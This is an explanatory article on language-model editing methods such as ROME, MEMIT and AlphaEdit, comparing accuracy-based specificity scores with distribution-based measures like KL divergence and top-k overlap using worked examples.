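# How specificity scores based on accuracy can miss changes in an edited language model, and what distribution-based measures reveal

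## How a fact is edited and what should stay the same

Model editing changes what a language model states about one fact without training the model again. Some of a model's answers are wrong from the start, and others go out of date because its training text ends at some date. Retraining a large model to fix them is expensive. An editing algorithm, or editor, instead changes a small share of the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. The edited model should then give a new answer to one question and answer all others as it did before.

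In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with the Louvre. They edited GPT-2 Medium, a small OpenAI model with 355 million weights, to place the museum in Rome. The new fact is deliberately false, so the model is unlikely to have learned it in training, and any trace of it in the output points to the edit. Here, Paris is the original object and Rome is the edit target. The pre-edit model is the model before the change, and the edited model is the model after it.

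Researchers can easily check that the edit worked by prompting the model about the Louvre. Checking that nothing else changed is much harder, because nobody can try every prompt. Researchers instead run the edited model on a sample of other prompts and summarize the results as a specificity score (some papers call the same property locality). The score depends on which prompts they choose and what they record about each output. The usual scores record only whether a chosen answer is still more probable than the alternatives, which leaves out much of the information in the model's output distribution.

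### What the model puts out

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, which usually contains tens of thousands, and converts these numbers into the probability that each token comes next. These probabilities add up to one, and together they form the next-token distribution. For example, after "The Louvre is in the city of", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.6, "Lyon" 0.05 and "Rome" 0.01, and spread the rest over all other tokens (these figures are invented).

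To write text, a program picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. An answer such as "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" therefore takes several steps, each with its own distribution. Because the probabilities in a distribution sum to one, an edit that raises the probability of "Rome" lowers the total probability of the other tokens by the same amount.

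### Writing one fact into one matrix

Locate-and-edit methods, the most relevant editors here, pick the layers thought to hold a fact and compute a change to their weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best known of these methods, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing).

A model of this kind is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Both add their results to the token's hidden state, a vector carried from layer to layer. To find where a fact is stored, Meng and colleagues ran the model on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved all the hidden states. They ran it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, which usually stops the model from answering "Seattle". They then repeated the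 noisy run many times, restoring one saved state each time, and noted which states brought the answer back. The results pointed to the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, ROME edits only layer 18.

The feed-forward part contains two matrices. The first, together with a simple nonlinear function, turns the hidden state into a long vector $k$. The second, $W$, multiplies that vector to give $v = Wk$, which the model adds to the hidden state. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a store of keys and values, in which the key $k$ represents the subject and the value $v$ represents what the model has stored about it. This is a simplification, since a single matrix has to hold many superimposed pairs, but it makes editing a fact a linear algebra problem, which ROME solves in three steps.

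1. The editor finds the key. It runs the model on a set of short texts that end in "Louvre", reads off $k$ at the last token of the name each time, and averages. The average, $k_*$, depends less on any one context than a single reading would.
2. It finds the new value. With all weights frozen, it replaces the feed-forward output at that token with a trial vector and adjusts the vector by gradient descent until the model gives "Rome" a high probability. A second term in this search, a KL divergence, discourages changes in how the model continues "Louvre is a". The vector that comes out is $v_*$.
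3. It changes $W$ so that $k_*$ now returns $v_*$.

For the last step ROME looks for the matrix that fits the old pairs with the least squared error while returning the new value exactly. The solution is

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

Here $C$ summarises the directions the old keys tend to occupy. The full set of keys a layer stores is unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 keys collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model. The change is a column vector times a row vector, so it is a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name.

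### Many facts at once

ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. For each layer it edits, MEMIT looks for the change $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \|(W+\Delta)k_i - m_i\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_k\|\Delta k\|^2.$$

The first part, the edit term, measures how far the changed layer is from returning the wanted value $m_i$ for the key $k_i$ of each new fact. The second part is the preservation term. The edit shifts the layer's output for an old key $k$ by $\Delta k$, and this term averages the squared size of that shift over keys sampled, again, from Wikipedia text.

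The preservation strength $\lambda$ is the weight an editor gives to leaving other stored associations unchanged. Its typical value is 15,000. It is this large because a sum over $n$ old associations equals $n$ times their average, and $\lambda$ stands in for $n$, the unknown number of associations already in the layer. A larger $\lambda$ preserves the old outputs more firmly but makes new facts harder to write. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, treat many later locate-and-edit methods as using variants of this two-part objective.

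*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out that ROME and MEMIT both balance preserving existing knowledge against memorising new facts, but that ROME imposes the new fact as an equality constraint, whereas MEMIT fits it only approximately, by least squares. However, MEMIT can solve for a whole batch of facts in one formula.

It also spreads the change across several layers, which are layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. The editor first assigns layer 3 a sixth of the total shift that the new facts require at layer 8. Changing one layer alters the input to all the layers above it, so the editor runs the model again before assigning layer 4 a fifth of the remaining shift. It continues upwards in this way to layer 8, where it applies all of the shift that is left.

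Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, object that editors of this type put too much weight on the edit term in practice. Their own method, AlphaEdit, drops the preservation term and restricts where the change may go. They collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and look for directions in key space that these keys don't use, known as the null space. From those directions they build a projection matrix $P$ and apply $\Delta P$ in place of $\Delta$. If $k$ is one of the sampled keys and the null space is exact, then $Pk = 0$ and

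$$(W + \Delta P)k = Wk.$$

In theory, the layer's output for a protected key therefore cannot change, however large the edit. The remaining terms of the objective fit the new facts, keep the change small and avoid disturbing facts from earlier edits. The editor computes $P$ once and reuses it for every later edit.

### Why other answers can move

All of these methods change a matrix that the model uses for every prompt. Each token produces a key at the edited layer, and the changed matrix multiplies that key even when the prompt has nothing to do with museums.

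With ROME one can work out from the update formula what happens next. For any other key $k$, the layer's output shifts by

$$(v_* - Wk_*)\cdot s(k), \qquad s(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The first factor is the full change that the edit makes for the Louvre. The second, $s(k)$, is a number that measures how much of this change applies to the other key. It equals 1 for the Louvre's own key and 0 only if the two keys are perpendicular after $C$ has reweighted the directions. If $s(k)$ is 0.1, the output for that token moves by a tenth of the Louvre's change, in the same direction. The later layers aren't linear, so they may damp or amplify this shift before it reaches the final probabilities.

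The edit is even more likely to affect prompts about the Louvre itself. The model processes text from left to right, so in "The Louvre was designed by" the key at "Louvre" forms before the model reaches "designed". The key is therefore the same as in a question about the museum's city, and the layer returns more or less the whole new value. Whether the model still names the right architect depends on what else the search encoded in $v_*$. The same applies to text that mentions the museum and then turns to something unrelated, where the Louvre edit did have side effects.

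MEMIT's preservation term doesn't remove the problem, because it penalises an average, which can stay low while a few keys shift a lot. It also covers only the kind of text in the sample.

AlphaEdit's guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the keys of a real model use nearly every direction at least a little. Fang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the eigenvalues, which measure how much the sampled keys use each direction, are rarely exactly zero, so the method counts a direction as unused when its eigenvalue is below 0.01. The edit therefore still has some effect on the protected keys, and Liu and colleagues seem right to call the null space "only approximate". Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, add that the protection covers one fixed sample of knowledge and assumes the editor took the subject's key at the right token.

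### What researchers ask of an edit

An edit must meet three requirements, which Meng and colleagues illustrate in the MEMIT paper by changing Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to baseball. Efficacy means that the model gives "baseball" a higher probability than "basketball" when it completes the sentence used for the edit. Generalization means that the change carries over to rewordings such as "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" Specificity means that other facts stay the same, so questions about Kobe Bryant or Magic Johnson still lead to basketball.

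None of these measures means much alone. An editor that did nothing would have perfect specificity, and one that made the model answer "baseball" to every question would pass the first two. Many papers also report fluency, because a badly damaged model may just repeat one word.

Two datasets supply most of the test prompts, and both were still standard in 2026. Meng and colleagues built one of them, CounterFact, for the ROME paper. It has 21,919 records, each specifying a false fact to which the pre-edit model should give a low probability. One record changes the location of Gazi University's headquarters from Ankara to Glasgow. The editing method uses the prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", and the record supplies two rewordings, one of which is "Gazi University is headquartered in".

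The record also lists ten neighborhood prompts, which are about subjects other than the edited one for which the original object, Ankara, is still the right answer. One is "AnadoluJet's headquarters are in", and others concern the Turkish Red Crescent and the Turkish Historical Society. Meng and colleagues chose subjects closely related to the edited one because they expected these to lie near it inside the model, where an edit is most likely to affect other facts too. In the formula above, $s(k)$ should be largest for these subjects.

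The other dataset, zsRE, was first built to help systems extract facts from text. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, turned each type of fact into ordinary questions, and later researchers adapted the collection for editing. Its facts are true, and its prompts are questions rather than sentences to complete, as in CounterFact. In one record, the question is "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" and the target answer is 1958. The rewording is "What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?" It is clumsy because, according to *EasyEdit* (2023), a toolkit for running editors, the rewordings come from back-translation, which means translating a question into another language and back.

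The Panzer record tests specificity with a single question, "When did the wave hill walk off end", with the answer "16 August 1975". The question is about a strike in Australia and is unrelated to the tank, because the researchers who added these questions drew them at random from the dataset. Meng and colleagues thought this was a poor way to look for damage, which is partly why they made CounterFact.

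Another problem with zsRE is that its listed answers are those the dataset's makers consider correct, and the pre-edit model may never have given them. *SUIT* (2025), a paper on a newer editor, describes an attempt to keep only the records where Meta's LLaMA3 produced the listed answers before any edit, including the answer to the specificity question. Of 19,086 records, 144 were left. Many of the model's replies opened with a word like "the" or "he", so the check rejected some that may well have gone on to the right answer. Either way, a test that compares the edited model with the listed answer does not compare it with the pre-edit model.

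## Specificity scores that count right answers

To compute an accuracy-style score, researchers mark each test prompt, or each token of an answer, as pass or fail and take the share that pass. Editing papers use several such scores, and the same output can pass under one and fail under another. Liu and colleagues explain them with an edit that changes Watts Humphrey's workplace from the Illinois Institute of Technology (the original object) to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (the edit target). Mike also works at the Illinois Institute, so "Where does Mike work?" is a neighborhood prompt, whose answer the edit should not affect.

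Suppose the edited model gives the following invented probabilities. Right after the question, "He" has a probability of 0.50, "Illinois" 0.06 and "Massachusetts" 0.04. "Institute" is the most probable next token after both "Illinois" (0.60) and "Massachusetts" (0.80). The tokens "of" and "Technology" then follow with probabilities so close to 1 that we can leave them out of the calculations below.

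### The original object against the edit target

Meng and colleagues introduced the Neighborhood Score together with CounterFact. For each neighborhood prompt, they compare the edited model's probability for the original object, $o^c$, with its probability for the edit target, $o^*$. The prompt passes if

$$P(o^c) > P(o^*),$$

and the score is the share of prompts that pass. C-accuracy is Liu and colleagues' name for the same test when the answers run to several tokens. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $q$ is then a product,

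$$P(y \mid q) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid q, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer tokens before position $t$. For Mike, the Illinois answer gets 0.06 × 0.60 = 0.036 and the Massachusetts answer gets 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.032. The prompt passes, though only just, and it would count no more if the Illinois answer were a hundred times as probable. It also makes no difference that the model would rather start its reply with "He".

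Liu and colleagues multiply an answer's token probabilities in their appendix, but in the main text they compare the average likelihood per token. When the answers differ in length, this choice can change which one scores higher. For example, suppose the right answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.08, 0.9 and 0.9, and a rival has one token with probability 0.10. The right answer scores below the rival if its probabilities are multiplied (0.065), but above it if they are averaged using a geometric mean (0.40).

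Neighborhood Magnitude measures the size of the gap by averaging $P(o^c) - P(o^*)$ over the prompts. For Mike alone, it is 0.004. Meng and colleagues report both measures for GPT-J. The unedited model had a Neighborhood Score of 83.0% and a magnitude of 7.3 percentage points. ROME edits lowered these to 78.9% and 5.2 points, a drop of about a twentieth in the score and more than a quarter in the magnitude. Constrained fine-tuning, which retrains one layer but limits how far each weight may move, ended at 78.6% and 6.8 points. The two editors have nearly the same score, but the magnitudes show that ROME disturbed the neighborhood prompts more. ROME's edits also carried over to far more rewordings (99% against 48%).

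Neighborhood Magnitude still depends on only two answers. An edit could move 0.30 of probability from "He" to "Nobody" after the question about Mike without changing the score or the magnitude.

### Matching a listed answer

C-accuracy requires an edit target that is a false alternative to the right answer. The unrelated questions in zsRE have no such alternative, so researchers instead compare the model's output with the listed answer, in two ways.

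S-accuracy, or sample accuracy, is the strict measure. The edited model writes its own answer, and the prompt passes only if the model generates exactly the listed string of tokens. The model in the example fails because it starts with "He", even if its full answer is "He works at the Illinois Institute of Technology". The abbreviation "IIT" would fail too.

T-accuracy is the share of answer tokens that the model ranks first under teacher forcing. In this method, researchers append the listed answer to the question and run the model once over the whole text. The model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written something else, so an early mistake can't carry over to later tokens, as it can when the model writes freely. For Mike, "Illinois" ranks below "He", but "Institute", "of" and "Technology" all rank first, so T-accuracy is 75%.

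Suppose that the edit leaks completely and "Massachusetts" becomes the most probable first token. If the model generated the whole answer itself, it would name the wrong institute for Mike. But T-accuracy is still three in four, because the test supplies "Illinois" before the model predicts the second token.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) criticised the use of teacher forcing to check whether edits succeed, and argued that a language model should judge the edited model's answers instead. The same objection applies to specificity. An edited model can get the first token of an answer about an unrelated fact wrong and still receive most of the credit, because teacher forcing supplies the correct token before the model predicts the next one. Scoring also stops at the length of the listed answer, so the model isn't penalised for any rambling text it would have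 generated afterwards.

### Matching the pre-edit model

Researchers don't need a listed answer to measure top-1 agreement. They run the original and edited models on the same prompt and count the positions where both rank the same token first. An unedited model therefore scores 100% by definition, which is not true of any score based on a listed answer.

Papers differ in which positions they test. Fang, Xie and Ran (2026), in *HoReN*, present an editor that leaves the model's weights alone and stores edits in a lookup table attached to one layer. They take the last $L$ tokens of each model's output, where $L$ is the length of the listed answer, and compute

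$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\big[z_j^{\text{pre-edit}} = z_j^{\text{edited}}\big],$$

averaged over all prompts. Here $z_j$ is the token at position $j$, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The listed answer supplies only the length. Liu and colleagues test a single position, the one right after the question, which avoids teacher forcing altogether. The drawback is that many replies open with a word like "He", so agreement there may say little about the fact. In the example, the models agree at this position as long as the pre-edit model also preferred "He", even if "Illinois" used to have a probability of 0.30.

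Ripa and Davies (2026), in *CounterMoral*, ran into this problem with the EasyEdit toolkit. They edited moral judgments in GPT-2 XL, for example so that cheating on an exam illustrated "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". EasyEdit's formula, as they give it, counts a pass when the edited model's output for a neighborhood prompt equals the pre-edit model's output. The outputs matched in every comparison, which Ripa and Davies took to mean that the distributions were equal. They then replaced the formula with the absolute difference between token probabilities before and after the edit, and found an average of 0.0004 for ROME and 0.0027 for IKE, a method that puts examples of the edit into the prompt. These differences are very small, but they show that the distributions had changed. The toolkit most likely compared only top-ranked tokens, which had stayed the same.

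Two questions sort all these scores: what the yardstick is, and how much of the output counts.

| Score | Yardstick | What counts | Result for Mike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighborhood Score, C-accuracy | Original object listed in the dataset | Order of two answers | Pass |
| Neighborhood Magnitude | Original object listed in the dataset | Gap between two answers | 0.004 |
| S-accuracy | Listed answer | The whole written answer | Fail |
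| T-accuracy | Listed answer | Top token at each answer position | 3 of 4 |
| Top-1 agreement | Pre-edit model | Top token at each tested position | Pass at the first position, if the pre-edit model also preferred "He" |

### One word for different quantities

Authors call nearly all of these "locality", which makes results hard to compare across papers. In *HoReN* the word means agreement with the pre-edit model. Ripa and Davies call their probability difference a "neighbourhood score", but lower values are better, the reverse of the original Neighborhood Score.

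Reported locality scores sometimes don't seem to match the paper's own description of locality. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes locality as preserving the original output for unrelated inputs. After 1,000 edits of Qwen3-8B with its own version of MEMIT, it reports a locality of 11.3% on CounterFact and 38.2% on zsRE. If these figures measured agreement with the pre-edit model, the edits would have changed most of the model's answers to unrelated inputs. Yet the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 72.5% at that point and still 70.5% after 10,000 CounterFact edits.

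The low figures would make much more sense if the scores came from comparing the model's outputs with listed answers. Before any edit, Liu and colleagues measured a T-accuracy of 38.6% on zsRE and an S-accuracy of 14.8% on CounterFact for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model from the same family. A model with a locality of 38.2% may therefore have hardly changed.

Studies also differ in which earlier model they compare the edited model with. In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) make thousands of edits one after another. They count an edit as successful only if the output for unrelated prompts matches that of the model just before the edit, rather than that of the original model. Small changes could therefore pass at every step and still add up to a large one.

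They report a locality of 0.91 on CounterFact after 4,000 edits of Qwen2.5-7B. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* reports a corresponding figure of 10.1% after 4,000 edits of Qwen3-8B. The models and editors differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the two groups measuring different things.

### The scores of a model nobody has edited

One way to test a specificity score is to apply it to the model before editing. Nothing has changed yet, so the model would get a perfect score if the measure captured only the effects of editing. Liu and colleagues ran this test on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They sampled 2,000 specificity prompts from each dataset and let the model answer freely. They then used a second language model, gpt-5-nano, to check whether each reply agreed in substance with the listed answer, and scored the prompts whose replies agreed separately from the rest.

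| Dataset and group | Share of prompts | S-accuracy | T-accuracy | C-accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, reply agrees | 33% | 0.5% | 40.6% | – |
| zsRE, reply disagrees | 67% | 0.0% | 37.6% | – |
| CounterFact, reply agrees | 51% | 35.7% | – | 97.6% |
| CounterFact, reply disagrees | 49% | 0.0% | – | 81.2% |

The model knew the answer to only a third of the zsRE prompts. For the rest, a specificity score based on the listed answer can't show that the edit preserved the model's knowledge, because the model didn't know the answer to begin with. Even when it did know the answer, it almost never wrote the listed string exactly, so S-accuracy on zsRE is close to zero before any edit and can hardly fall.

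T-accuracy has the opposite fault. It was 37.6% on questions the model got wrong and only three points higher on questions it got right. If an edit made the model forget every zsRE fact it knew, and the forgotten questions then scored like the unknown ones, overall T-accuracy would drop only from about 38.6% to 37.6%, even though the model had lost all the knowledge the test is meant to protect.

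Liu and colleagues attribute the high scores on unknown items to fluency. A model trained on a lot of English text assigns a high probability to "Institute of Technology" after "Massachusetts", regardless of the question. In the product formula above, only the first factor depends much on Mike, while the later ones mostly reflect which words usually follow each other. Under teacher forcing, each of these easily predicted tokens counts as much as the one that expresses the fact.

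The same effect can distort C-accuracy. In the example, "Institute" is more likely after "Massachusetts" than after "Illinois". If the probability of "Illinois" fell from 0.06 to 0.05, it would still be more likely than "Massachusetts" as the first token. But the whole correct answer would have a probability of 0.030, against 0.032 for the incorrect one, so the model would fail the prompt. A pre-edit model can fail for this reason too, which helps explain why its C-accuracy on CounterFact is 89.3% rather than 100%.

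Besides fluency, partial knowledge probably helps explain the 81.2% on CounterFact. A model asked where AnadoluJet has its headquarters might answer "Istanbul", which the judge would mark as wrong. It could still rank Ankara above Glasgow because it has learned that the airline is Turkish. Passing such a prompt takes some knowledge, but much less than recalling the listed fact.

C-accuracy can stay high even when a model has lost all the knowledge being tested. If the model forgot every CounterFact answer it knew, and those prompts then behaved like the prompts it already couldn't answer, the score would fall only from about 90% to 81%.

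### What the scores are good for

These scores have remained standard partly because they are easy to compute and interpret. Researchers can calculate C-accuracy from the edited model's probabilities for two answers per prompt, without keeping the pre-edit model or storing its output distributions. The result is a percentage that is easy to understand, and for each failure, researchers can look up which fact the model got wrong and what replaced the correct answer.

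The Neighborhood Score is also well suited to detecting one serious kind of damage, in which the edit target spreads to other subjects. Meng and colleagues, for example, used several editors to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL. One of these, KE (Knowledge Editor), uses a separately trained network to predict the weight changes. After the KE edit, the model wrote that Robert Millikan, another physicist, worked in medicine and had attended medical school. ROME left Millikan's field unchanged. The unedited model had wrongly called him an astronomer, and a specific edit should preserve even that mistake, though a test that required the right answer would have counted this as a failure.

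Neighborhood Score and Neighborhood Magnitude are enough to reject an editor that causes large unintended changes, without a full comparison of distributions. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer in GPT-J made every edit succeed, but the Neighborhood Score across the whole test set fell from 83.0% to 10.3%. Neighborhood Magnitude was –50.7 points, so for subjects the edits weren't meant to change, the edit target was on average far more probable than the right answer.

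The random questions in zsRE can miss such leaks. In tests by Meng and colleagues, GPT-2 XL scored 24.2% on these questions before editing, and between 23.2% and 24.9% after editing with each of seven editors. KE, the editor that made the model describe Millikan as a doctor, looked harmless on zsRE because it scored highest, slightly above the unedited model. On CounterFact, KE lowered the Neighborhood Score from 78.1% to 30.9%. The two datasets also use different edits, so the scoring rule isn't the only difference between these results.

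## Measures that compare whole output distributions

A distribution-based measure compares the edited and pre-edit models' token probabilities, or their rankings of many tokens, instead of giving a single pass or fail. Researchers run both models on the same text and record the probability that each gives to every token in the vocabulary. They need the pre-edit model or a stored copy of its outputs, but no list of right answers.

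### KL divergence, term by term

The most common measure of this kind is KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. If $P(w)$ is the probability of token $w$ under the pre-edit model and $P^*(w)$ its probability under the edited model, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P^*) = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\ln\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}.$$

Every token in the vocabulary contributes one term. If the edit did not change the token's probability, the ratio is 1 and the logarithm is zero. If the probability halved, the logarithm is 0.69, and if it doubled, −0.69. Each logarithm is multiplied by $P(w)$, so tokens that were likely before the edit count most. Single terms can be negative, but the sum cannot, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

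The edit that moves 0.30 of probability from "He" to "Nobody" after the question about Mike registers in neither the Neighborhood Score nor the Neighborhood Magnitude, but it produces a divergence of 0.42 nats. "He" falls from 0.50 to 0.20 and contributes 0.50 × ln 2.5 = 0.458. "Nobody" rises from 0.01 to 0.31 and contributes –0.034. All other terms are zero. Since $e^{0.42} \approx 1.5$, the edited model assigns tokens drawn from the pre-edit model probabilities that are lower, by a factor of about 1.5 on geometric average, than the pre-edit model does.

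KL divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, because it depends on the direction. Take two outcomes with probabilities (0.5, 0.5) before the edit and (0.9, 0.1) after it:

$$0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.1} = 0.51, \qquad 0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.37.$$

The divergence from the pre-edit to the edited model is large mainly when a previously likely outcome has lost most of its probability. The divergence in the other direction weights each outcome by its new probability, so it grows most when an edit makes a previously very unlikely outcome likely. For example, an edit that moves a man to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology might raise the probability of "Cambridge", where the institute is located, from 0.0001 to 0.10 on an unrelated prompt, while all other tokens shrink in proportion. The divergence from the pre-edit to the edited model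 is then only 0.10 nats, against 0.60 in reverse. If "Cambridge" fell from 0.10 to 0.0001 instead, the two values would be swapped.

Two related measures give the same value whichever distribution comes first. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is 0.4 in the two-outcome case. It lies between 0 and 1 and is easy to interpret, but it counts a fall from 0.10 to 0.0001 about as much as a fall from 0.60 to 0.50, even though the first nearly eliminates an answer. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean of the two distributions' KL divergences to their average. It is 0.10 nats in the two-outcome case and at most 0.69 nats in any case. Its square root, 0.32 here, is the Jensen–Shannon distance.

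### From ROME's search to a specificity score

Meng and colleagues already used KL divergence in 2022, but inside ROME and not to score it. While the editor searches for the new value vector $z$, it tries to keep

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z[x \mid p']\,\big\|\,P[x \mid p']\big)$$

small, where $p'$ is a prompt of the form "{subject} is a" and $P_z$ is the model with the trial vector in place. This goes from the changed model to the original, the reverse of the later measures, so it mostly discourages continuations that the original model would hardly ever have produced. After "The Louvre is a", the model should go on to "museum" and not to "city". The term covers only the subject of the edit, however, and it may carry little weight. In the EasyEdit settings that Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, used for ROME, its factor is 0.0625. When Meng and colleagues then tested specificity on other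 subjects, they went back to comparing two answers.

A year later, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues used the divergence itself as the score. To calculate Neighborhood KL Divergence, they run both models on each neighborhood prompt, compute $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P^*)$ for the next token and average over the prompts. They wanted to catch changes in tokens that are neither the original object nor the edit target. In their Louvre example, mentioning the museum made "Vatican" more likely as well as "Rome", but the two-answer scores leave out the probability of "Vatican".

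The new measure responds only weakly to such a change. In this direction, a word whose probability rises from almost zero has a tiny weight, as with "Cambridge" above, so its rise affects the measure mainly through the probability that other tokens lose. Measuring at a single position can also miss a change in the fact in question. If an edit turns "New York" into "New Jersey", both models may give "New" the same probability, and the difference appears only one token later. The measure also doesn't show whether a change was for the worse, since it would rise even if the edit happened to make the model more confident in a right answer.

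### Why the 2023 values are so small

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues report values between about 0.0000003 and 0.00003, whereas Liu and colleagues report 0.43 nats for MEMIT on CounterFact prompts with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The choice of model doesn't explain this gap, because the two groups' figures for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, 0.00000029 and 0.81, differ by a factor of nearly three million.

The 2023 figures can't be KL divergences in nats because they are inconsistent with other results in the same paper. Pinsker's inequality states that KL divergence is at least twice the square of the total variation distance. In GPT-J, ROME lowered the Neighborhood Magnitude, the average difference between two tokens' probabilities, by about 0.02. A change of that size requires an average total variation distance of at least 0.01, and therefore a mean KL divergence of at least 0.0002. The reported value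 is 0.0000035, nearly sixty times smaller than that minimum.

The most likely explanation is that the code divided each sum by the vocabulary size. In PyTorch, the library most such code uses, the built-in KL function divides by the number of elements by default, and the documentation warns that the result isn't the true KL divergence. GPT-2 and GPT-J have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. Multiplying by that number turns the GPT-J figure for ROME into about 0.18 nats and the GPT-2 XL figure for MEMIT into about 0.015, both plausible values. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues don't mention such a division, and their formula doesn't include one, so this remains an inference. The division wouldn't affect their comparisons between editors, since the divisor would be the same for all of them.

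The two results for GPT-2 XL would still differ by a factor of about 55. Much of this difference probably comes from the number of edits. The 2023 study made one edit at a time, while Liu and colleagues wrote 2,000 facts into the model at once.

### Top-k overlap

KL divergence has no upper limit, and few readers know whether 0.43 nats is a lot. Liu and colleagues therefore add a measure on a percentage scale. They list the $k$ most probable next tokens under each model, right after the question, and compute the share that the two lists have in common. If $A$ is the pre-edit set and $B$ the edited one,

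$$\mathrm{Overlap}_k = \frac{|A \cap B|}{k} = 1 - \frac{\|\mathbf 1_A - \mathbf 1_B\|_1}{2k}.$$

The second form expresses the overlap in terms of a distance between the two sets. $\mathbf 1_A$ is a vector with one entry per vocabulary token, which is 1 if the token belongs to $A$ and 0 if it doesn't. When a new token replaces one of the top five, the two vectors differ in two entries, so the distance is 2 and the overlap is $1 - 2/10 = 80\%$. With $k = 1$, the measure is top-1 agreement.

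The following table applies the measures to three invented changes in the next-token probabilities after the question about Mike. Before the edit, the five most likely next tokens are "He" (0.50), "The" (0.08), "Illinois" (0.06), "Mike" (0.05) and "Massachusetts" (0.04).

| Change | KL, pre-edit to edited | KL, edited to pre-edit | Total variation | Same top token? | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
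| 0.30 moves from "He" to "Nobody" | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.30 | No | 80% |
| 0.30 moves from "He" to "Illinois" | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.30 | No | 100% |
| "Cambridge" rises from 0.0001 to 0.10, the rest shrink in proportion | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | Yes | 80% |

In the second row, a large shift leaves the top-5 overlap at 100% because both tokens were already in the top five and the measure ignores their order and probabilities. The measure can also exaggerate a tiny change. If the tenth and eleventh tokens have probabilities of 0.0041 and 0.0040, a negligible change can swap them and lower the top-10 overlap by 10 percentage points.

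Liu and colleagues' formula doesn't establish their claim that agreement on the top $k$ tokens implies a bounded divergence in the part of the distribution that matters most for generation. For example, if the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 and the edit swaps those probabilities, the top-2 overlap is still 100%, but the KL divergence is 4.4 nats. Reporting results for several values of $k$ reduces the problem, and Liu and colleagues do so for 1, 5 and 10. They also report the KL divergence as a baseline and claim no novelty for it.

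### Which positions count, and which tokens

So far, both models have predicted one token, but Jeong and colleagues measure every position in the text and sort the results into two groups. They append the answer to the prompt, as in "The Louvre is in Rome", and run both models over the whole sequence. Prompt KL covers positions where the models predict later words of the prompt, such as "is" after "The Louvre". Target KL covers positions where they predict the answer. The last word of the prompt, "in", counts toward Target KL because the next token is "Rome".

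On the edited prompt, target KL has an obvious flaw, which is that a successful edit raises it. Say the edit lifts "Rome" from 0.01 to 0.90 and shrinks every other token in proportion. Nothing has changed except what the user asked for, but the divergence is 2.2 nats. Jeong and colleagues therefore also compute non-target KL. They remove the answer token $a$ and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one again,

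$$q(v) = \frac{P(v)}{1 - P(a)}, \qquad v \neq a,$$

then do the same for the edited model and take the KL divergence between the two results. In this example it is zero. The two measures fit together exactly: target KL at a position equals the divergence for the simple choice between "Rome" and "anything else", plus $1 - P(a)$ times the non-target KL.

Ordinary fine-tuning changes the relative probabilities of the tokens other than the edit target. Jeong and colleagues show that it lowers each of these tokens' scores by an amount proportional to the token's current probability. If "Paris" has probability 0.60 and "Lyon" has 0.05, the first update lowers the score for "Paris" by twelve times as much, so the edit can unintentionally reorder the remaining answers. Their editor, also named KLOD, fine-tunes the model with non-target KL as a penalty. They tested the penalty by itself with 3,000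 CounterFact edits of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Top-1 agreement on unrelated prompts was 41.3%, and it fell to 32.9% when they included the edit target in the penalty. This supports their view that a full KL term works against the edit.

A low non-target KL may not always be desirable. It is lowest when "Paris" remains the strongest alternative to "Rome". A model that had fully incorporated the move might reasonably rank another Italian city second, and the measure would count that as drift.

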